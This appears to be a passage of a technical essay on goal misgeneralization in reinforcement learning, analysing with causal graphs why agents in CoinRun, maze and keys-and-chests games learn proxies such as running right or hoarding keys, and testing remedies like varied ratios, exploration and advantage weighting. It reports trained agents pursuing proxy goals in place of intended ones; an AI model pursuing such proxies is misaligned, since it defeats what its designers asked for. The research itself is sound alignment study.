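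A short list of random levels is very unlikely to produce a perfect correlation, such as the cheese always being in the corner. If the cheese lands in the corner in 6% of levels, the chance of it landing there in all five of five random levels is 0.06⁵, or less than one in a million. But an agent that plays the same few levels repeatedly can memorize them.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* found that agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. *DRED* describes a way to measure how well an agent can tell its training levels apart, using a simple classifier to identify the level from the output of the last network layer that the actor and critic share. If the classifier can do this, the actor has the information to recall a route for each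 level without looking for the cheese.

Choosing seeds by their content is a stronger form of selection. For each of eight Procgen games, including the maze and CoinRun, the same researchers handpicked one seed whose level was especially hard to explore. Their standard agent earned no reward in any of the eight games after 200 million steps. With only one level, every position is constant, but an agent that never earns reward has no reason to learn either the proxy or the true goal.

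The agent's success can also determine which levels it sees. In another of their experiments, each episode began with the first level of a fixed sequence, and the agent advanced only by completing its current level. It rarely got past the twentieth. Agents became competent on the early levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the researchers put the levels in random order. This was a capability failure, since the agents did not pursue any goal competently in the new levels.

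### Filters for solvable levels

Whether a maze is solvable depends on both its walls and the position of its goal. Solvability is therefore a common effect of the two, so filtering out unsolvable mazes can make the walls and the goal position correlate.

Suppose a generator draws sparse or dense walls and puts the goal near the start or far from it, with equal and independent chances. Out of 1,000 mazes, the filter might keep these:

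| Walls | Goal | Mazes drawn | Solvable | Mazes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Near | 250 | 100% | 250 |
| Sparse | Far | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| Dense | Near | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| Dense | Far | 250 | 10% | 25 |

Before filtering, the goal is near the start in half of the dense mazes. After filtering, it is near the start in 150 of the 175 dense mazes (86%), compared with 53% of the sparse mazes. An agent trained on the filtered mazes could learn to search near the start whenever it sees many walls.

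How many mazes a solvability filter removes depends on how the generator builds its walls. It would remove no Kruskal mazes, because the mouse can reach every cell in them. *jaxgmg*, a code library for studying goal misgeneralization, offers Kruskal mazes but also "block mazes", in which each cell becomes a wall independently of the others, so walls may surround the cheese. *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search* (2022) uses a random maze generator as a baseline. Only about 0.2% of that generator's mazes were solvable, so a filter would remove nearly all of them.

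Generators can also build the condition into their placement rules. Procgen's Heist game, which Langosco and colleagues adapted for their keys-and-chests environment, places keys and locks at random, subject to the level being solvable. A key can't lie behind the lock it opens, for instance, so the positions of keys and locks depend on each other. Procgen's designers believed that over 99% of levels in each game were solvable, but did not guarantee it.

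Other filters control difficulty. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) describes a set of 100 mazes, each 10 by 10, for testing AI models that can both read and produce images. The maze generator keeps a maze only if it has a unique shortest path whose length falls in a chosen range. That length depends on how far the goal is from the start and how much the path winds, so if the range allows only long paths, a goal close to the start must have a winding path to it.

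### What removing each filter should change

The graphs predict different results for each filter. None of the experiments above removed the filters one at a time, so they did not test the predictions in the table.

| Filter | Expected change in the levels if the designer removes it | Expected effect on the corner proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only levels with the cheese in the corner | The cheese is again at random places, and the original mix of mazes returns | Most levels now distinguish corner from cheese, so training penalizes the proxy |
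| Use a fixed list of seeds | Chance correlations shrink, and memorizing levels becomes harder | None, if the generator itself puts the cheese in the corner |
| Keep only solvable levels | Dense mazes with distant goals return, though many are unsolvable | Little or none |
| Keep only paths of a certain length | Nearby goals with short, direct paths return | None, if the cheese stays in the corner |

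If the designer had fixed the cheese in the corner instead of selecting levels where it was there, undoing that change would have the same effect on the cheese's position but would leave the mix of mazes as it was. Letting the cheese vary within a larger region around the corner would partly undo the change.

Removing the solvability filter may also do little to reduce the correlation that the filter appears to create. The mouse earns nothing in an unsolvable maze whatever it does, so training on these mazes doesn't favor any policy. All its rewards come from solvable mazes, where goals tend to be closer when the walls are dense. It could therefore learn to search close to the start with or without the filter. A method that selects levels by regret should also skip unsolvable mazes, since no policy could do better in them than the mouse's.

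*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that some of its test levels were unsolvable, so even an agent that always sought the cheese would not get a perfect score. The paper instead compares scores with those of agents trained only on levels from the generator that puts the cheese elsewhere, which it takes as the highest to expect. Without that comparison, one could mistake an agent's failure to reach unreachable cheese for evidence that it had the wrong goal.

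## Keys, chests and moving right: proxies that do cause reward

The experimenters created the link between cheese and corner in the corner maze by putting the cheese there, but keys are linked to chests because the agent needs a key to open a chest. An agent that learns to collect keys has therefore learned something true about its training levels. It can still do badly in other levels, because keys are useless once there are more of them than chests.

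### An agent that collects too many keys

Langosco and colleagues took the idea for the game from Matthew Barnett, who proposed it in 2019. The agent adds a key to its inventory by walking over it, and each chest it opens uses up one key and earns a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and this ratio was reversed in the test.

In the test, the trained agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this while chests remained unopened.

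The agent's average return was much lower in the test than in training. That alone is weak evidence of a wrong goal, since even a perfect agent has to walk farther when there are fewer chests. The detours for useless keys are better evidence, because an agent that sought only chests would have no reason to make them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a rebuilt version on a 13-by-13 grid. Levels have either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows, or after 128 steps. The paper reports the average number of keys in the agent's inventory. In levels with 3 chests, an agent carrying more than 3 keys must have picked up some that it can't use. Agents that earned little reward in these levels tended to carry more keys.

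This measure would be easier to interpret with a baseline. The agent picks up any key it walks over, so it will collect some by accident, and an agent that couldn't find the chests would also end up with a full inventory. A scripted agent that opened the chests as fast as possible would show how many keys an agent can't avoid collecting. This script should be easy to write, since the paper already computes the best possible return for each level by comparing 21,600 orders in which the agent might collect keys and chests.

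### What a key is worth

The graph of events, again a reconstruction, has the keys in the middle:

```
policy → route → keys collected → chests opened → reward
                 number of chests → chests opened
```

Collecting keys mediates between the agent's route and the reward, as vitamin C does between eating fruit and avoiding scurvy. Keys would bring no reward if every lock were jammed, but with the locks working, removing a key from a training level would mean the agent could open one fewer chest. By contrast, removing the wall at the end of a CoinRun level would not change the reward for touching the coin.

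The graph has an arrow from the number of chests to the chests opened because each chest opens only once. An agent that collects k keys in a level with c chests can open at most min(k, c) of them, meaning the smaller of the two numbers. The worth of the k-th key is the difference it makes to that maximum:

worth of key k = min(k, c) − min(k − 1, c)

This equals 1 when k is at most c, and 0 otherwise. The table gives its values for the levels of the rebuilt game and for an example with the two-to-one ratios of Langosco and colleagues.

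| Keys in the level | Chests in the level | Most chests the agent can open | Worth of the keys, in chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 for each key |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 for each of the first three, 0 for the last seven |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 for each key |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 for each of the first four, 0 for the last four |

In the first and third rows, there are never more keys than the agent can use, so "collect every key" and "collect every key you can use" lead to the same behaviour. The agent therefore has no opportunity to learn that the second rule is better.

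Since keys alone give no reward, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines the proxy goal as an imaginary reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η lies between 0 and 1. If η = 0.2, an agent that uses every key in a level with 3 keys and 10 chests scores 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 3 under the proxy. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that opens a chest as soon as it has a key also scores 3, because the episode ends at the third chest. An agent that first collects all ten keys scores 10 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 8.6. An agent pursuing the proxy would therefore delay opening the last chest until there are no keys left to collect, as the agent of Langosco and colleagues did.

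Collecting surplus keys greatly reduces the agent's return mainly when it leaves too little time to open the chests. Both teams discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a chest opened at step s counts as 0.999^(s−1). Suppose the agent could open its three chests at steps 10, 20 and 30, for a return of 2.94. If it first spent 60 steps collecting the other keys, the return would fall to 2.77, a loss of 6%. A detour of 100 steps would push the third chest past the 128-step limit and reduce the return to 1.78, a loss of 39%.

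We can also see from these numbers why the paper calls its levels only approximately distinguishing or non-distinguishing. If all 10 keys lie on the shortest route through the chests, collecting them takes no extra time. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that prefers keys may still collect them earlier than it should and reach its first chest a little late.

### Changing the ratio or the reward

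In CoinRun and the corner maze, the designer can give the agent evidence against the proxy by moving the coin or the cheese. Moving keys and chests would not provide such evidence, because the formula for a key's worth includes the number of chests but not their positions, which only affect how long the agent takes.

The experiments support this. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on generated mazes with varied layouts, and it still learned to collect surplus keys. In the rebuilt game, the level generator places walls, keys, chests and the mouse at random in both kinds of level, so the two kinds differ by design only in the numbers of keys and chests. Random walls occasionally cut off so many chests that a level with three keys has more keys than reachable chests, but with ten chests this must be rare.

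The graph instead implies that the designer should vary the ratio of keys to chests. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Varying the ratio therefore worked, but a few such levels were not enough. Selecting levels by estimated regret helped less reliably in this game, and one such method did worse than random drawing.

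Replacing all the old levels with new ones would not be a good remedy either. In the paper, agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did not earn high returns when keys were scarce. How much a key is worth depends on the ratio of keys to chests, so an agent has to see more than one ratio to learn the relationship.

The designer could also change the reward, for example by subtracting 0.1 for every key the agent picks up. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, this doesn't change which policy is best. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that collects every key and one that collects only useful keys both earn 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that collects every key earns 3 − 1 = 2, while the other still earns 2.7. The change therefore increases the penalty for collecting surplus keys, but the designer still needs levels that have some.

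A change to the reward can work without extra keys if it makes some chests worthless. Suppose eight of the ten chests are grey and give no reward. Only two chests are then worth opening, so the third key has no value, and the agent can learn this from levels with just three keys. This change effectively raises the ratio of keys to rewarding chests. No published experiment on this game seems to have tried either change to the reward.

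A related experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* supports varying, during training, the condition that makes the proxy useful. An agent in a grid world collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield both disappear, so shields lose their value as the monsters die out. Agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely reached that stage. In 200-step episodes, they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

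Longer episodes give the agent more practice of every kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having no monsters. But the causal graph does predict this result. The shields had a real effect in both settings, and the agents learned the limits of that effect once training included situations where it was gone.

### Moving right

The actor in CoinRun seems to have learned a proxy of the same kind. Moving right brings the agent closer to the coin as long as the coin lies to its right, which in a standard level is true from the first step to the last:

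```
moving right → distance to the coin → touched the coin → reward
place of the coin → distance to the coin
```

When the coin is placed at random, moving right still helps at first. Once the agent has run under the coin or jumped over it, each further step to the right makes the reward less likely.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use an example small enough to calculate such a reversal. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

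- if it chooses right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it chooses left, 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Choosing right raises the chance of getting the cheese by 0.40. If the probability of cheese on the right is changed to 0.1, choosing right lowers that chance by 0.40. The causal graph has an arrow from choice to cheese in both cases, but the effect changes sign.

Whether the mouse adapts depends on when the change happens. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the policy is chosen, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it can't. A mouse trained over many episodes with the cheese mostly on the left will start to choose left, but if the cheese moves only after training is over, the mouse will keep choosing right. Langosco and colleagues changed the ratio of keys to chests and the place of the coin after training, so their agents couldn't adapt.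 Mixing other ratios into training makes the same kind of change early enough for agents to adapt to it.

This gives a precise way to separate two kinds of misleading proxy. Let x be the proxy event. If the correlation between x and reward comes from a common cause, then observing x and setting x by hand give different results within the training levels:

P_train(reward | x) ≠ P_train(reward | do(x))

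If x has a real effect that does not carry over, setting x by hand gives different results in training and in the test:

P_train(reward | do(x)) ≠ P_test(reward | do(x))

A proxy can both cause reward and share a common cause with it. For example, some mazes may make both keys and chests easy to reach, which strengthens the correlation between them in training beyond what the effect of keys alone would produce. But setting the number of keys by hand in the training levels would still change the reward.

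| Proxy | What it does in training | Condition for the effect | When the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the end wall as an object | The wall itself has no effect on reward | None | Never present |
| Move right | Brings the agent closer to the coin | The coin is to the right | The agent has passed the coin |
| Collect keys | Allows the agent to open one more chest | Unopened chests outnumber the keys in hand | There is a key for every remaining chest |
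| Pick up shields | Protects the agent from a monster | Monsters remain | The monsters are gone |

The classification depends partly on how one describes the proxy. The end wall does not cause reward, but walking towards it leads to the coin in every standard level.

A method that removes spurious correlations could discard the end wall as a proxy but not the keys, because an intervention in any training level would confirm that keys cause reward. More exploration would not help either, because the agent's estimate of a key's value in those levels is already correct. The agent would need a level where that estimate is wrong.

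### From the coin to the actor

So far the graphs have treated the agent's policy as a single node. In training, the reward affects the policy partly by way of the critic:

```
touched the coin → reward → critic's estimate → actor's update → later routes
                   reward → actor's update
```

The critic learns from the reward which situations come before a coin, and its estimates guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues examined the two separately in CoinRun and found that they had learned different proxies.

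The critic was tested on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its average value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

The critic's task in training helps to explain this. For an agent that is n steps from the coin and has a probability p of surviving until it gets there, the expected discounted reward is

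10 · p · 0.999ⁿ

With 100 steps to go and a 70% chance of survival, the correct value estimate is about 6.3. With 5 steps to go and a 99% chance, it is about 9.9. The estimate should therefore rise towards the end of the level, and the end wall reliably shows that the agent is close. The coin adds no information, because in training it always lies beside the wall. A critic that responds to the wall and ignores the coin can be perfectly accurate in every standard level.

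The test might still have missed a small effect of the coin. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, but the coin sometimes had a noticeable influence too, as did enemies and buzzsaws. They caution that the direction of these influences is hard to interpret, and conclude only that the wall appears more important than the coin.

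To test the actor, they built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. If the actor sought what the critic rated highest, the agent should have stopped at the wall, or come back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of stopping at about 2.6%. In the typical episode they show, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall.

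Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor's goal is "move right" while the critic's is "move to the wall", and they call the actor's goal a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy. In terms of the table above, the critic's proxy is a bystander and the actor's is a movement that did cause reward, so one trained agent can contain both kinds of proxy.

The critic and the actor can disagree about the wall because they have different tasks. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which changes along the level, and the wall is useful for that estimate. The actor chooses the next action, and in a standard level moving right is best almost everywhere, whether or not a wall is in view. No training episode continued beyond the wall, so the actor never learned to stop there or turn back. The experiment rules out an actor that seeks the wall, but it can't show whether the actor represents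 a destination or only has a strong habit of going right.

### Why the actor and the critic need separate nodes

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, draw the actor and the critic as two decision-makers with different objectives, in a diagram adapted from Kenton and colleagues. Their example has only one step. The actor chooses an action a, which leads to a new state and a reward r. The critic chooses a function q that predicts the reward as y = q(a). The actor's objective is to make the prediction y as high as possible, and the critic's is to make the error between y and r as small as possible:

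```
actor's action → new state → reward → critic's error
actor's action → predicted reward → critic's error
critic's function → predicted reward
```

Neither the actor nor the critic aims at the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues nevertheless argue that one can validly replace this diagram with a simpler one, in which a single agent chooses actions to maximize reward. If the critic predicts the reward correctly, an actor that maximizes the prediction also maximizes the reward, so the simpler diagram correctly describes what the pair will do.

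In CoinRun's test levels, the critic gives high estimates at the wall even when the coin is elsewhere, so maximizing its prediction is no longer the same as maximizing reward. But the two-part diagram doesn't accurately describe the trained agent when the wall is passable, because an actor that maximized the critic's estimate would have stayed at the wall.

The missing element is time. During training, the critic's estimate affects the actor's update. During the test, training has stopped and the arrow is gone:

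```
Training:   critic's estimate → actor's update → trained actor
Test:       screen → trained actor → action
            screen → trained critic → estimate
```

A graph with one node for "the agent's goal" could not show this change. It would have to represent Langosco and colleagues' agent as seeking the wall and walking past it at the same time.

In these agents, the actor and the critic both take their input from a shared network that processes the image, so a change in how that network represents coins could affect both. The passable-wall result shows that the actor and the critic can still produce inconsistent outputs from the same processed image.

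The critic's value estimates are therefore uncertain evidence of whether the actor has learned a wrong goal. A high value for the coin would not prove that the actor seeks coins, and Langosco and colleagues warn that the actor could misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. Correcting the critic would help only if the actor were then trained further, in levels where the corrected estimates favour different actions.

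### Do agents learn keys because keys come more often?

Langosco and colleagues also suggest that agents may learn a proxy because it is less sparse than the true goal, meaning that agents achieve it more often. They consider collecting keys less sparse than opening chests.

Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent can never open more chests than it has collected keys. Early in training, a clumsy agent may well collect many keys and open few chests. Once it plays competently, it still collects each key before opening a chest, but the two events happen almost equally often. With 3 keys and 10 chests, a good agent collects 3 keys and opens 3 chests.

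Frequency alone is also an incomplete explanation, because the game gives no reward for a key, however often the agent finds one. The critic can turn finding a key into a signal for the actor. Once the critic has learned that an agent with a key will probably open a chest, its value estimate rises when the agent picks up a key. The actor's update then strengthens the actions that led to the key, before the agent opens a chest.

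To see how the scarcity of keys affects this signal, suppose that a level offers one opportunity to open a chest for a reward of 1, and ignore discounting. The signal at each event is the reward received plus the change in the critic's estimate.

| | Keys scarce, chests common | Keys common, chests scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a key | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of then opening a chest | 90% | 50% |
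| Estimate at the start | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Estimate with a key in hand | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Signal on picking up the key | 0.90 − 0.45 = +0.45 | 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05 |
| Signal on opening the chest | 1 − 0.90 = +0.10 | 1 − 0.50 = +0.50 |

The overall chance of reward is the same in both columns, and the agent needs one key and one chest in each. But where keys are scarce, the agent gets most of the signal when it picks up the key, because getting a key is hard and opening a chest afterwards is almost automatic. PPO, the algorithm actually used, spreads signals over several earlier steps, so the division would be less sharp. The calculation still suggests that levels with twice as many chests as keys would teach the actor to value keys, even if it picked up keys and opened chests equally often.

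Both explanations may be partly right, and the published results don't decide between them. One could record how much the critic's estimate rises at each key and chest during training, then put the trained agent in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests and measure the estimate as it picks up the fourth key. If the estimate rose as much as it did for the first three, the critic would have learned that keys are valuable without learning why. The passable wall is a reason to test the actor separately, for instance by starting with 10 keys in the agent's inventory and checking whether it still looks for more.

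The actor's attempts to collect keys from the inventory display suggest a simpler habit of heading for anything on the screen that looks like a key. This habit can't fully explain the excess key collection, because the agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also collected too many keys. Their input puts inventory keys and maze keys on separate layers, so they didn't need to tell the two apart by appearance.

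## Correlations produced by the agent's own behaviour

In the cases so far, the proxy and the true goal were correlated in the training levels whatever the agent did. An agent's own behaviour can also help produce a misleading correlation. Early in training, the agent tries many actions and ends up in many different situations. Once it settles on a policy, it keeps encountering the same few situations, and things that vary independently in the game become correlated in its experience. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

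Suau and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that fetches coffee by a short corridor and makes copies in the printer room. The robot normally enters the printer room only to make copies, so its location becomes a proxy for the order it received. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with a photocopy. They also cite earlier studies in which agents relied on a game's timer or on their own posture. On a familiar route, an agent can use either to tell how far it has got.

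### The Frozen T-Maze

The main experiment uses a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. On the first square, the agent sees a green or purple signal that matches the correct goal. It receives +1 for reaching that goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. The agent observes its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes its recent observations, so it can remember the signal.

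A trained agent takes an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Because the two paths don't overlap, the agent's location reveals the signal from the second step onwards. The agent can then ignore the signal and still reach the correct goal every time.

In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze pushes the agent from one path to the other. An agent that saw a green signal may now be on the lower path, which it normally takes only after a purple signal. It continues to the purple goal and gets the penalty.

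Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, which Langosco and colleagues also used. The agents' average return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as they settled on their two paths. To see why, the researchers changed only the signal in the agents' recorded observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agents' actions near the goals, where it mattered. This influence was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, while the signal's influence on the first move had grown.

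### The arrow that the policy adds

Suau and colleagues draw one graph of the maze for random actions and one for the learned policy. In simplified form, they look like this:

```
Random actions:   signal → reward ← final location ← first move
Learned policy:   signal → reward ← final location ← first move ← signal
```

The learned policy adds an arrow from the signal to the first move. The signal is then a common cause of the agent's location and its reward. With random actions, an agent that reaches the green goal has seen a green signal only half the time, and its average reward there is zero, ignoring step penalties. Under the learned policy, it has always seen a green signal and always receives +1.

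Their definition of policy confounding compares observing with intervening, as in the sailors' example. When the agent relies only on its location, the definition requires that, for some location and action,

R_π(location, action) ≠ R_π(do(location), action)

where R_π is the expected reward under policy π. The definition also covers cases where the intervention changes what happens next instead of the immediate reward. The ice comes close to such an intervention, because it changes the agent's location without changing the signal.

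Suau and colleagues write that the designers of Langosco and colleagues' training environments deliberately put the misleading correlations into them. In Suau and colleagues' own maze, the agent helps to create the correlation. The word "deliberately" fits Langosco and colleagues' corner maze better than CoinRun, where the published generator already put the coin at the end. But the distinction holds for both, because in neither does the correlation depend on the agent's policy.

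*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes a related distinction between learning a shortcut reward function and learning a shortcut policy. The boundary is not sharp, since an agent that walks competently to the purple goal after a green signal might also seem to be pursuing the wrong goal. A more useful distinction is whether the agent's actions in training can reveal that the proxy is a poor guide. In the original T-Maze, an agent can discover that location is a poor guide by crossing to the other path, whereas no action in a standard CoinRun level reveals that the end of the level is a poor guide to the coin.

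### Remedies tested in small mazes

Most of the remedies that Suau and colleagues tested expose the agent to a wider range of routes. PPO learns only from episodes played under its current policy, whereas DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also learns from stored experience of earlier policies. DQN still performed optimally on the ice long after it had settled on the best routes when it could store 100,000 steps of experience, but its performance there declined when it could store only the latest 10,000. The smaller store was enough if the agent kept choosing random actions 10% of the time. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline.

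Random actions did not work in Key2Door, another of the test environments. There the agent starts near the left end of a corridor, collects a key at that end and opens a door at the other. In the test it starts near the door without the key, and an agent that has learned to rely on its location heads straight for the door.

Figures in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggest why noise had so little effect. In this version of the game, an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to location 6, near the door. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has the key on 99.9% of its visits there. Replacing 20% of an optimal agent's actions with random ones produces that 90% rate, because there are two possible actions and half of the random ones are also correct. The agent starts so close to the key that it very rarely reaches the door without it.

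The 2025 study investigates a different remedy, which changes how strongly each experience affects training. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it. The action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average return the agent expects in its current situation. Either can determine how much an update strengthens an action. Suau calculates both at location 6 for an agent that takes only its location into account:

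| How often the agent takes the best action | Has the key at location 6 | Q-value of moving right, with key / without | Advantage of moving right, with key / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 / 0 | +0.305 / −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 / 0 | +0.040 / −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 / 0 | +0.006 / −0.994 |

With Q-values, every successful move to the door strengthens "move right", while a move to the door without the key has a value of zero and so doesn't count against it. With advantages, the success hardly matters once it has become routine, but the rare mistake has almost its full effect. Suau proves a general version of this:

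advantage = (1 − p) × (Q-value − average Q-value of the alternatives)

Here p is the probability of this particular situation and action among all those the agent treats as the same. More common combinations get less weight.

Subtracting the expected return doesn't change the average update over all possible experience. Any benefit must therefore come from training on limited samples, which may contain only the common situations. Larger batches of experience should then help agents trained on Q-values. They did in Key2Door and in a third environment, Diversion, where a sign forces the agent onto an unfamiliar row, but they made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

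Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, and averaged the results over ten runs. In all three environments, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions. Agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered versions.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 experiments, where PPO failed even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes the failure to a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. In the altered version of Key2Door, PPO did poorly with this rescaling and well without it. A batch that contains only routine successes has tiny advantages, and rescaling probably makes them large again.

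It is less clear that the weighting itself kept the agents using the signal in the Frozen T-Maze. Agents trained on advantages also continued to take many different routes, while those trained on Q-values settled on one path for each signal. That variety alone could have kept the signal useful. Suau does not claim that the remedy works in more complex games, since all three environments were built to show policy confounding.

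### Whether behaviour adds to the CoinRun failure

A CoinRun agent almost never sees a coin behind it during training, whether it plays well or badly, because the generator puts the coin against the wall at the far right and touching it ends the episode. The agent's policy is therefore not the main reason it lacks this experience.

The policy could still contribute, because an agent that has become good at the game spends nearly all its time running right and gets little practice at going left. *CoinRun* shows a trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind the agent. It may not have learned that the coin matters, or it may lack practice at responding to a coin on its left. Going back was possible in that level, since another agent did so after further training on levels with moved coins.

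One could test whether settled behaviour contributes to the failure by training two groups of agents with the coin always at the end of the level. The first group would play normally. Agents in the second would start at random points in the level or occasionally be moved off their route. Both groups would then play levels with the coin elsewhere. If settled behaviour does contribute, the second group should run past the coin less often.

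The kind of detour matters. From any starting point in a standard level, running right still leads to the coin, so random starts alone give the agent little reason to change its habit. A stretch of level that forces the agent to go left would be more informative. The table shows the reward that three possible agents would earn, assuming that each gets past every obstacle:

| What the agent has learned | Standard level | Level with a stretch leading left | Coin away from the end |
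|---|---|---|---|
| Keep moving right | 10 | 0 | 0, unless it hits the coin by accident |
| Go to the end of the level | 10 | 10 | 0, unless it hits the coin by accident |
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Forced detours could therefore teach the agent that moving right is not always correct, but they would not teach it to prefer the coin to the end of the level. The agent might replace one proxy with another.

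No published study seems to have run this experiment in CoinRun. The closest is *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), which begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length. A separate agent, rewarded for finding new situations, acts during this phase. The main agent takes over where the explorer stopped, so it trains from many more starting points.

They tested the method on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game and exploration phases of up to 200 steps. Test performance seemed to improve in three games, got slightly worse in two and showed no significant change in the other eleven, including CoinRun. They suspect their explorer was not very good at finding new situations.

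Even a large improvement in CoinRun would have been weak evidence about the agent's goal, because the coin was also at the end of the test levels. The obvious next step is to test the same two groups of trained agents with the coin elsewhere, which would require no new training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides some indirect evidence from its rebuilt version of keys and chests. The generator starts the mouse at a random place, yet agents still learned to collect surplus keys. Random starting points therefore did not prevent that proxy, although they may have weakened it. Testing whether they weakened it would require a comparison with agents that always start in the same place.

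### Why exploration cannot separate the coin from the end

Exploration does help when the agent's usual behaviour keeps it from seeing evidence that its training levels contain. Weltevrede and colleagues show this with a cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm. Along the shortest routes, the colour perfectly predicts the correct move. But the agent can also move between the ends of the arms, and it then has to make different moves against the same background.

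Ordinary PPO learned the training levels but did not perform reliably with a new background colour. Agents that began each episode with up to eight random steps did significantly better. Colour was correlated with the arm the agent was on, both because the designers paired each colour with a starting arm and because the agent's efficient routes kept it on that arm.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) defines a situation as reachable if some policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it in the training levels. Exploration can only add reachable situations to the agent's experience. In the cross-shaped grid, the correlation between colour and correct move disappears once the agent trains on every reachable situation. In CoinRun, the generator puts the coin at the end of the level and no action can move it, so the coin is there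 in every reachable situation.

Suppose that an agent in the T-Maze explores by choosing its path at random in 10% of episodes, and so takes the wrong one in 5%. If it goes by location, it gets −1 instead of +1 in those episodes, which lowers its average reward by 0.1 per episode. If it remembers the signal, it can cross over and avoid most of that loss, so training favours the signal. In standard CoinRun levels, by contrast, the equation in the CoinRun section shows that the difference in average reward between seeking the coin and seeking the end is exactly zero, however much the agent explores.

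Training on advantages can't create that difference either. It gives more weight to rare experiences, but an agent in standard levels never sees a coin away from the end. The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues also had a critic, whose estimates PPO normally uses to calculate advantages, and it still learned to run right.

When Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues increased exploration by adding random moves to a DQN agent's experience in a game with four connected rooms, the agent did slightly better in new levels, but its value estimates became less accurate on average. Starting each episode with a separate exploration phase improved its performance in new levels further and kept the errors in its value estimates low.

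Exploration would be more useful in CoinRun if the generator sometimes left ground beyond the coin. An agent that ran past the coin could then turn back, touch it and earn a reward it would have missed by staying at the end of the level.

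## How to tell the causes of the correlation apart

### Different graphs can train the same agents

An agent learns only from the levels it plays. If the generator places the cheese independently of the walls, for example, setting the cheese's position by hand gives the same mix of mazes as keeping only the levels where the cheese is already in that position. The two methods have different causal graphs, but agents trained on their levels will differ only by chance.

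To put this more precisely, let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the levels in the order the agent plays them. Let u stand for all the other randomness in training, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's random choices of action. The trained agent θ is then a function of both:

θ = f(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, u)

If two pipelines give every sequence of levels the same probability and treat u alike, they are equally likely to produce any given agent. So no test of the agents can show which pipeline trained them.

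Two pipelines with the same mix of levels can still produce different agents if they present the levels in a different order. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained some of them further on a different object. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the two stages could significantly change which objects the agents preferred afterwards. If one pipeline chooses levels according to the agent's performance, the other must do so in the same way.

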